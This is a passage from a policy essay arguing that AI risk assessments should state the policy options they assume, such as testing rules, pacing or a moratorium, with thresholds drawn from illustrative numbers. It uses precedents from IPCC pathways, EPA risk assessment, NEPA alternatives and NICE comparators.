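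The IPCC's 2018 report on limiting warming to 1.5°C made the assumption easier to see by setting out four example pathways side by side. One used no bioenergy with carbon capture, while another used it to remove about 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100, roughly 30 years of the world's current emissions. Governments could see how much a slow start on cutting emissions would depend on the technology.

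The same report assessed the geophysical, environmental, technological, economic, social and institutional obstacles to each option separately. This is more useful than a single feasibility rating, since a technology that engineers can already build may still have no regulator or public support. However, the report defined feasibility as the degree to which people consider an option possible or desirable, or both, which combines whether an option can be carried out with whether it should be. The IPCC's 2022 report on mitigation defined feasibility more narrowly, as the potential for an option to be put into practice.

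### Advisers who narrow the choice and advisers who widen it

Pielke accepts the IPCC's consensus on climate science, but in *On the Value of "Consensus"* (2006) he complained that people used it more often to advance political agendas than to help develop policy. In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, he develops this complaint into a distinction between ways of giving advice.

Pielke compares an expert to a local whom a visitor asks where to eat. An *issue advocate* narrows the choice by trying to persuade the visitor to go to one restaurant. An *honest broker of policy alternatives* widens or clarifies the choice by describing the restaurants in town and letting the visitor decide. Other experts only publish research or answer factual questions.

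Pielke accepts advocacy, but he objects when advocates claim to report only the science while arranging it so that a single option seems to remain. He also thinks that one expert can rarely act as an honest broker, and that a committee whose members disagree has a better chance.

Facts alone are enough when people share a goal. If a tornado is approaching, everyone in the building wants to survive and only needs to know whether it will hit. Governments need a broker more when people disagree about goals or the facts are very uncertain, and both are true of AI.

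Nobody can list every option, so even an honest broker narrows the choice to some extent. Adding options doesn't always help. Modellers gave governments a longer list by including carbon removal, but it was not yet available, and it made the other options look less urgent.

### Starting from the options

For many years, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dealt with most chemicals in two stages. Scientists estimated how dangerous a chemical was, and then officials decided what to do about it. Many people traced this order to a 1983 National Research Council report, known as the Red Book, which was meant to stop officials from bending the science to suit their policies.

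The process became very slow. The National Academies reported in 2009 that some major assessments took more than ten years. The EPA had been assessing trichloroethylene, a solvent linked to cancer, since the 1980s and still hadn't finished.

*Science and Decisions*, a 2009 report by a National Research Council committee, proposed starting assessments from the options. Officials, scientists and the people affected would first agree on what the problem was and what anyone could do about it, and "no intervention" would usually be one of the options. Scientists would then carry out only the assessments that helped tell the options apart, in only as much detail as the decision required. Before officials chose, the scientists would check whether the results distinguished between the options, and go back to planning if they didn't.

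The committee gave an example that applies to the two advisers. Suppose one credible model predicts a risk from a chemical and another predicts none. The committee would have assessors report the chance that each model is right and the best option in each case, rather than average the two predictions into a single best estimate.

A report that gave the minister only the two advisers' average of 27.5% would support pacing. That is the right choice if the minister has to decide immediately, but the report would not show that neither adviser would choose it.

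Adam Finkel, an expert on risk regulation, has developed this into "solution-focused risk assessment." In *Channeling Synthetic Biology Through "Solution-Focused Risk Assessment"* (2014), he argues that risk assessment became more rigorous over the previous 25 years but has often not been useful, because assessors work apart from any real discussion of solutions. For example, a traditional assessor might ask how much of each of five chemicals to allow in plastic water bottles, while a solution-focused assessor would ask how to give people cold drinking water and might compare the bottles with public fountains.

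Assessing one hazard at a time can also miss the dangers of its replacement. After the United States set stricter workplace limits on the solvent methylene chloride in 1997, manufacturers promoted an unregulated substitute that turned out to damage nerves and cause cancer in animals. An assessor who began by listing the ways to strip paint or clean metal would have had more reason to examine the substitute.

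Finkel and colleagues applied the method to six cases in synthetic biology, the engineering of living things for new purposes. For each, they identified a human need and compared the risks and benefits of different ways to meet it. *A solution focused comparative risk assessment* also applies the method to synthetic biology. It notes that policymakers hesitate over the technology until they understand its risks better, although the technology could reduce some of today's greatest risks to health and the environment. Policymakers face a similar difficulty with AI.

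The main objection to telling scientists the options is that they may shade their findings towards the one their superiors prefer. In response, the National Academy of Sciences committee recommended clear roles, published assumptions, records of each stage and yearly independent reviews of selected decisions. It also pointed out that hiding the options from scientists offers little protection, because an official can still order them to make a risk look smaller.

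Whoever writes the list of options could also manipulate the result by leaving some out. The committee replied that officials already do this quietly when they pick a single control measure and ask scientists to evaluate it. It wanted the EPA to respond in writing to every suggested option, either by evaluating it or by explaining why other options were plainly better. The National Academies' *Toward Improved Risk-Based Decision-Making*, a chapter of the same report, proposes that a team of senior staff from across the agency draft the list and revise it during the assessment. These safeguards would make manipulation easier to spot, but industries with more money and expertise would still find it easier to get their options considered.

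Others have taken up parts of the proposal. A later National Academies report built on it to deal with uncertainty about costs and technology as well as health. In Europe, *Exploring the 'solution space' is key* recommends assessing early on the options for cleaning up polluted rivers and lakes. But in 2016 Congress told the EPA to decide, without considering costs, whether an industrial chemical's risk was unreasonable, and to choose restrictions only afterwards.

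### The duty to compare alternatives

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires US federal agencies to write a detailed statement before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment. An agency deciding whether to approve a dam, for example, must describe the likely effects and compare the dam with alternatives, though the Act does not dictate its decision. The statement must also identify any irreversible commitment of resources, which helps the agency see what choices it would be giving up.

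An agency compares only alternatives that would serve the project's purpose, so how it describes that purpose largely determines which ones it considers. In 1997, a federal appeals court ruled against the Army Corps of Engineers over a planned reservoir in southern Illinois. The Corps had described the purpose as supplying a city and a neighbouring water district from a single source, so it never studied supplying them separately. In 1991, another court allowed the Federal Aviation Administration to compare only approving an air cargo hub in Toledo, Ohio, with doing nothing. The court accepted that the purpose was to bring the hub to Toledo, which ruled out every other city.

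The rules on alternatives have changed repeatedly. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued regulations that required all agencies to consider doing nothing, and even reasonable alternatives they had no power to carry out. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*, changes in 2020 limited the alternatives agencies considered, and the next administration reversed this.

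In 2023 Congress amended the Act itself, which had required agencies to discuss "alternatives to the proposed action". The new text, in the U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of national environmental policy*, requires "a reasonable range" of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and meet the purpose and need of the proposal. It also mentions a no-action alternative for the first time, and requires an analysis of any environmental harm from not going ahead. This is useful because people often treat doing nothing as harmless, when a decision not to build a railway, for example, may leave thousands of lorries on the road.

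The Council on Environmental Quality removed the regulations in 2025 and confirmed the removal in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), on the ground that it may have no authority to bind other agencies. Many agencies have written their own procedures instead. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" in cases under the act. The ruling was mainly about which effects an agency must study, but it will probably make judges more willing to accept a short list of alternatives too.

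An agency must therefore still compare alternatives, but it has more freedom to decide which ones. Congress may be about to change the duty again. In November the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a bill to speed up permits, and the House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December (Groetzinger, 2026, *House passes BAAJA, locking in Trump's attacks on public lands*). The White House welcomed its passage (*Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades*, 2026). As introduced, the bill would add a statement to the Act that the Act prescribes a procedure and requires no particular outcome (U.S. Senate, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*).

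These changes are partly a response to the time it takes to compare alternatives. The council found that statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took about four and a half years on average. The Supreme Court blamed the delays on agencies' fear of lawsuits, which led them to write ever longer documents. Because an agency can lose in court for leaving out an alternative, it has a reason to include many that nobody would choose.

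### Choosing what to compare a new drug with

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which new medicines to pay for. Before it reviews the evidence on a drug, it publishes a document called a scope, which names the patients, the outcomes that matter and the treatments to compare with the drug. Manufacturers, doctors and patient groups can comment on a draft.

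The other treatments, called comparators, are normally those that doctors in the health service already use. NICE usually leaves out drugs that the service is funding only provisionally while researchers collect more evidence, which keeps the list short and realistic.

To compare treatments for different diseases, NICE uses the *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY). One QALY is a year in full health, or two years in a state of health that people rate as half as good. NICE works out how much the health service would pay for each extra QALY. For many years, it usually considered a drug good value if that figure was below £20,000 to £30,000, and in late 2025 the government agreed to raise the range to £25,000 to £35,000.

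Leaving out one comparator can reverse the verdict. The figures below are invented.

| Treatment | Cost per patient | QALYs per patient | Cost of each extra QALY compared with standard care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | £10,000 | 2.0 | |
| Older drug, no longer under patent | £12,000 | 2.5 | £4,000 |
| New drug | £25,000 | 2.7 | About £21,400 |

If the scope lists only standard care, the new drug looks like good value at about £21,400 per extra QALY. If it also lists the older drug, the new drug costs the health service £13,000 more than the older one and adds only 0.2 of a QALY, or £65,000 per extra QALY. NICE should then reject the new drug and recommend the older one.

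The manufacturer has a strong interest in which comparators are on the list. With a limit of £30,000 per QALY, the new drug could cost up to £31,000 per patient if standard care were the only comparator, but only £18,000 if the older drug were included. Settling the comparators in advance makes it harder for anyone to drop the older drug after seeing that it lowers the price the new drug can justify.

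The new drug is in the same position as the illustrative moratorium at a risk of 14%, which is better than the baseline but worse than incremental measures.

Manufacturers usually run their trials years before NICE writes the scope, and may test the drug only against a placebo or a treatment that English doctors don't use. In that case, NICE has to rely on indirect comparisons between separate trials, which are less certain than a direct trial. Medical practice can also change during an appraisal, leaving a comparator out of date by the time NICE decides.

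### What carries over to AI

NICE can give a verdict because it has a common measure of benefit and a rough limit on what to pay for it. AI policy has neither, so the loss people assign to a moratorium depends on their values. But they don't need a common measure to list the options a moratorium should be compared with. Two ministers with opposite values could agree that any case for a moratorium should compare it with pacing as well as with doing nothing.

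NICE's list also changes slowly, because doctors mostly prescribe next year what they prescribe this year. But the list of AI policies grew repeatedly between June and November 2026, so an AI assessment that took as long as a typical environmental statement would describe options from several years earlier. The EPA committee's plan to revise the list as work proceeds suits AI better than NICE's practice of fixing it at the start, though revising the list makes it easier to drop an inconvenient option.

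The evidence on AI policy options is also much weaker. NICE can usually draw on trials in which some patients took the drug and others didn't, while nobody has tried a moratorium on advanced AI. Environmental agencies, too, have to predict a dam's effects before anyone builds it, but they can study other dams.

NICE and the agencies also advise or make decisions within a single country. The health service normally has to fund a drug within three months of NICE recommending it. An international halt to AI would need the agreement of several governments, so the IPCC is the closest precedent. Its experience with carbon removal shows how easily a list of options can end up including something that no government has undertaken to do.

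The American dispute over purposes applies to AI almost unchanged. A government that describes its purpose as staying ahead of China in AI rules out a moratorium before anyone has estimated the risk, whereas one that describes its purpose as getting the benefits of AI without a catastrophe has to compare a moratorium with the other options. Officials may choose the first description without noticing that it excludes a moratorium.

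The EPA committee's rule that officials should answer every suggested option in writing would also require little of a government. An official who left a moratorium off the list would have to give a reason, which would show whether the official thought it was impossible or simply not justified by the risk.

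## Stating the assumed options in an AI risk assessment

Governments can now draw on two international scientific assessments of advanced AI, which describe many possible measures but don't recommend policies. Neither states which decisions readers are expected to face or which options are assumed to be open, so readers have to guess from the measures described.

### What two international assessments assume

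Governments at a 2023 summit in Bletchley Park, England, asked for a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. The second edition of the resulting *International AI Safety Report* came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The advisers gave only technical feedback, and Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content.

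Their main idea about policy is the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is clear may adopt useless or harmful measures, while governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is about when to act, but how bad it is to act too early depends on the measure. In the illustrative numbers, if AI turns out to carry no risk, incremental measures cause a loss of 0.2 and a moratorium causes a loss of 8, so the dilemma is much milder for a government considering testing rules than for one considering a moratorium.

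Bengio and colleagues' chapter on managing risk covers the tests and safety plans that companies already use, technical safeguards such as content filters, the special problems of models that anyone can download, and ways for society to withstand harm, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Their stated aim is to inform people about current approaches. A survey of current approaches can easily leave out a policy that nobody has adopted, even if it would be a good option.

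Bengio and colleagues do mention halting development, as something companies have promised to do themselves. OpenAI's safety framework commits the company to halting development of a model that reaches a "critical" level of danger until the model's safeguards are good enough, and Meta's has a similar rule. Bengio and colleagues also list "red lines", limits on what AI may do or how people may use it, among the ways to reduce risk, and note that these are hard to agree on and enforce. They mention pacing in a discussion of jobs, where it means introducing AI into workplaces slowly enough for workers to adapt.

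The options they assume are easiest to see in their discussion of AI escaping human control. They explain that experts disagree about how likely this is because of differing views on how capable AI will become, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it. They then ask how to support better tests and safeguards, and whether to have rules about what AI systems may access and do in places such as power grids. Someone writing those rules most needs to settle where people will deploy AI and how it will behave there, while someone considering a halt to training would care more about how capable the next models will be.

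Bengio and colleagues also say that it is difficult to assess how likely AI models must be to undermine human control "to warrant mandatory mitigation". They list this as a gap in the evidence. More research on AI could fill only part of that gap, because the answer also depends on which measures the government would make mandatory. With the illustrative numbers, a 2% risk is enough to warrant incremental measures, while a moratorium is warranted only at a 30% risk if pacing is available.

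The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a similar mandate. In *A/RES/79/325* (2025), the resolution that sets out the panel's work, the UN General Assembly asks for a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the panel's 40 members present the report to a meeting of governments and can update the UN on their work up to twice a year. They released a preliminary version on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first full report in 2027.

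The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes. It finds that these instruments are fragmented and that people rarely measure whether they work. It concludes that "most instruments needed already exist; the open question is how to apply them".

Whether that is true depends on what the instruments are for. Later that month, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to slow AI, which they thought the world lacked. Both groups could be right if the panel meant tools for testing, reporting and liability. The panel does not discuss slowing or halting development. It comes closest when it says that better rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting should ensure that society does "not build and deploy systems with a potential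 for catastrophic harm". Taken literally, this goal might require banning some systems, but none of the rules the panel mentions would stop a company from training them.

When a risk assessment leaves out policy options, readers supply their own. The Australian government's web page about the work of Bengio and colleagues says that they make no specific policy recommendations. It then describes their scenarios for AI progress and concludes that developers, researchers and policymakers need to "adopt appropriate risk management practices". A campaigner for a moratorium could conclude from the same scenarios that governments need one. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch, Bengio said that "the ball is in policymakers' hands".

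### What to write down

An assessment panel could state its assumptions in a page or less. The statement should give:

1. the decision, and who will make it
2. the date
3. the baseline, including which existing laws and promises the panel expects to hold
4. each option, with the person or body that would act and the scale of the action
5. the options left out, and whether the panel thought them infeasible, had no mandate to consider them, or did not analyse them
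6. the threshold for each option, as a range
7. the disagreements that would change the choice among these options, and those that would change it if the next stronger option were available
8. the events that would make the panel revise the statement.

A global panel has trouble with the first item because it writes for 193 governments with very different powers. The United Nations panel reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. A minister in Kenya or Norway can't halt the development of frontier models, but can support a treaty or restrict how hospitals use the models. The panel could write one list of options for governments that have leading AI companies to regulate and another for governments that don't. A third list for companies would be useful, since the private sector produced 91%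 of the notable models.

The reason for leaving an option out matters because it determines how readers who disagree can respond. If the panel thought an option infeasible, a reader can try to show that it is feasible. If the option fell outside the mandate, the reader can ask for a wider mandate or consult another body. If nobody analysed it, someone can commission the work. The UN panel explains its omission of military AI well, stating that the General Assembly limited its work to non-military uses and that this also rules out some risks from chemical and biological weapons. It gives no such explanation for leaving out a slowdown in development.

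Thresholds should be ranges because they depend on how costly people think each policy is compared with a catastrophe. If the costs in the illustrative numbers could all be 50% lower or 50% higher, the thresholds would vary in proportion, from 1% to 3% for incremental measures, 3% to 9% for pacing, and 15% to 45% for a moratorium. An expert who puts the risk at 10% would choose the same policy anywhere within these cost ranges, as would an expert at 50%. The choice of an expert at 20% would depend on the costs, because 20% falls within the moratorium's range.

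When the evidence won't support even a rough range, the panel should say so and still list the options. Bengio and colleagues and the UN panel both report that there is little evidence on how well existing measures work in practice.

The last item should list only events that change the list of options or move a threshold. For example, two governments might open talks on a treaty, engineers might find a reliable way to check what a data centre is doing, or a company might abandon a promise that the baseline assumes it will keep. The release of a more capable model usually wouldn't require a new statement, because even if it raised people's risk estimates, they could compare the new estimates with the old thresholds.

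### A specimen and a poor version

Here is what a national panel might write for the minister, using the illustrative numbers.

> This statement, dated December 2026, concerns the minister's choice of policy on advanced AI. The baseline is present law, with companies keeping most of their voluntary promises. The minister could also make the country's AI companies test models and report incidents (incremental measures), or limit the computing power they use to make models more capable (pacing). The ministry asked the panel not to assess a moratorium, and the panel did not analyse subsidies for safety research. Incremental measures are the best choice if the risk of catastrophe under the baseline is above 2% (range 1–3%), and pacing is the best choice if it is above 6% (3–9%). The ranges reflect different views of how the policies' costs compare with a catastrophe. Experts who put the risk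 at 10% and 50% would both choose pacing, while an expert who puts it at 5% might choose either policy. If a moratorium were available, the expert at 50% would choose it, because it is the best choice above 30% (15–45%). The panel will revise this statement if any government proposes talks on a moratorium.

The poor version is shorter and easier to read.

Expert estimates of the risk from advanced AI range from 5% to 50%, but most experts agree that governments should strengthen oversight, which is justified even if the risk is low. More drastic measures are not realistic at present. Uncertainty about the level of risk should therefore not delay action.

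| Words in the poor version | What the minister can't tell from them |
|---|---|
| "range from 5% to 50%" | Whether the estimates assume that companies keep their promises |
| "governments" | Which governments, when only a few have leading AI companies to regulate |
| "strengthen oversight" | Whether this means testing, at a cost of 0.2, or pacing, at a cost of 2 |
| "even if the risk is low" | How low it can be, since 1% would not justify even the testing |
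| "more drastic measures are not realistic" | Which measures, and whether they are impossible, unwise or outside the panel's instructions |
| "should therefore not delay action" | That the experts would disagree about what to do if a moratorium were available |

The poor version also has no date. Everything in it could be true, and the experts who put the risk at 5% and at 50% may well both support testing. But a minister who read it would conclude that their disagreement doesn't matter for any option, when it matters for all but the milder ones.

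The specimen could be improved too, because it assumes the minister could secure a moratorium, whereas most governments could only try. If, as before, an attempt succeeds 30% of the time and failure adds 1 to the loss, but the minister would now fall back on pacing, the expected loss of trying is 4.5 + 54p, compared with 2 + 60p for pacing alone. The threshold therefore rises from 30% to about 42%. The expert at 50% would still narrowly favour the attempt.

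### How these statements go wrong

People who write a list of policy options can make a dispute about AI risk look important or trivial without changing any claim about AI. Adding pacing made the dispute over whether the risk is 10% or 25% moot, so a research group that wants money to study the level of risk has a reason to leave pacing out. A company that wants to stop discussing risk has a reason to list nothing stronger than testing. Readers can check a list's influence by adding the nearest missing option, whether milder, stronger or in between, and seeing whether the conclusion changes. It also helps to know who wrote the list and whether they wrote it before they saw the risk estimates.

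Adding an option can also mislead. Suppose the list includes closing every large data centre, which costs 50 and cuts the risk by 65%. A moratorium is better at any level of risk, so adding the closure changes none of the thresholds. But a minister skimming the list might now see the moratorium as the moderate choice. Removing every option that is never the best one prevents this.

Some options are too vague to rank. If the risk is 5% and "stronger oversight" means testing, it reduces the expected loss from 5 to 4.7. If it means pacing, the expected loss stays at 5, which is no better for the minister than doing nothing. Bengio and colleagues found the same problem in the safety frameworks that companies publish. Many describe similar approaches, but they differ in how often companies test their models and in whether a company would pause development or delete the model. An option is specific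 enough if two people who agree about the risk and what matters would rank it in the same place.

If a risk estimate doesn't state which policies it assumes, policymakers may reject a policy because the estimate already includes its benefits. Suppose an expert thinks that the risk would be 8% without new policies, but expects the government to adopt pacing and so gives an estimate of 4.8%. The minister takes this as the risk without new policies, sees that it is below the 6% threshold for pacing, and adopts only incremental measures. The risk is then 7.2% instead of 4.8%.

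Baselines can also rise over time. Some companies judge a new model by its *marginal risk*, meaning how much it adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can build up to a large total even if each one looks acceptable. If ten releases each add half a percentage point, every release would pass a limit of one point, but together they could raise the risk from 1% to 6%. At 1% the minister should do nothing new, and at 6% pacing is as good as incremental measures. A panel can avoid this by comparing each new model with a baseline from a fixed date.

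Thresholds can contain unstated value judgements. If one panel sets a threshold of 30% for a moratorium and another sets 3%, they may still agree about AI and about moratoriums. The second panel may treat a catastrophe as ten times worse because it counts the loss of future generations. A reader can check by asking what each panel weighed the moratorium's downsides against. Words like "proportionate" and "acceptable" are a warning sign of an unstated judgement, because a risk is acceptable only in return for something.

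The thresholds in companies' safety frameworks are mostly levels of capability that trigger extra safeguards, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and not levels of risk at which one policy becomes better than another. Bengio and colleagues note that these frameworks, unlike safety rules for aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. They also note that there is no established way to check a developer's pre-release decision that the risk is acceptable. Each company must have some view of how much danger the benefits justify, but outsiders usually can't see it.

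A list of policy options can go out of date. Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published before December 2025, and their February report came out months before the heads of several leading AI companies backed pacing. A minister who relied on it in the autumn would have had a good account of the risks but an outdated list of responses. The writers hadn't made a mistake, since the options changed after they finished, but putting a date on the list would have shown the minister what to update.

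### Should a scientific panel list options at all?

An assessment can list policy options without breaking its promise not to prescribe, though some people will object that it can't. Saying that pacing is the best choice above a certain risk, given certain costs, is different from telling a government to adopt pacing. A government that estimates a lower risk or higher costs can use the same sentence to justify doing less. This also applies to the UN panel, but its case is harder because the General Assembly wrote the word "non-prescriptive" into its mandate.

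The UN panel already judges some options. It says that banning children from all generative AI would conflict with useful applications in education and health care and would not protect adults. It calls a platform for dialogue based at the United Nations "one promising option". Because the panel comments on some options in passing, it has a weaker claim to neutrality than if it treated every option the same way.

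The objection is stronger against thresholds, because calculating one requires deciding how bad a moratorium is compared with a catastrophe, and scientists have no special authority on that. A panel could avoid this decision by starting with a risk estimate and calculating the most harm a policy could do and still be worthwhile, rather than assuming the harm and calculating how high the risk must be. The maximum harm is 100 times the risk estimate times the extra share of the risk that the policy removes. The illustrative numbers give the following results.

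| Change of policy | Extra share of the risk removed | Highest worthwhile extra cost if the risk is 5% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline to incremental measures | 10% | 0.5 | 5 |
| Incremental measures to pacing | 30% | 1.5 | 15 |
| Pacing to a moratorium | 20% | 1 | 10 |

The panel would estimate only the share of the risk removed, which is a hard but factual question. The minister would then decide whether the loss from moving from pacing to a moratorium is greater or smaller than a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. Most people would find that question uncomfortable, but a minister should answer it rather than a panel of scientists.

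Another worry is that putting a moratorium in an official document makes it respectable. This has some basis, since carbon removal became a standard assumption in climate policy partly because modellers kept including it. But the panel would print the threshold beside the option, which could make a moratorium less attractive, because the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5%, far below the illustrative threshold of 30%. Leaving the option out also influences readers, who may assume that the experts considered it and found it absurd.

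A panel can limit its influence over the list by following a rule, such as including every option that a government, a member of a legislature or a leading AI company has formally proposed. By December 2026 this would cover pacing and a ban on superintelligence, so critics could hardly accuse the panel of inventing them. The rule would favour people with access to power, and the panel would have to list good ideas from elsewhere as options it had not analysed. The panel should also record what would have to happen before anyone could use each option, which would have helped readers of the climate pathways.

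The third objection is that governments would never approve such a list. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, and under that process a country with large AI companies would probably fight over any line about slowing them down. But neither AI assessment requires line-by-line government approval. Bengio and colleagues control their own text, and the UN panel's members serve in a personal capacity and had full discretion over what to include.

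Governments can still withdraw their support. The General Assembly approved the UN panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The Inquirer quoted an American representative, Lovelace, as saying the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. The UN panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. No worldwide slowdown could work without the United States, and a UN document that listed limits on American companies might make American officials trust the panel even less.

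The panel could reduce this danger by publishing its list of options separately from the evidence, so that a government could reject the list and still accept the evidence. Its mandate allows it to issue short thematic briefs between yearly reports, and it already plans one on governance instruments and how well they work. National bodies could also write their own lists from the shared evidence. A list that an American agency wrote for Congress would be harder for American officials to dismiss as foreign interference, and it could include options that only Congress can choose.
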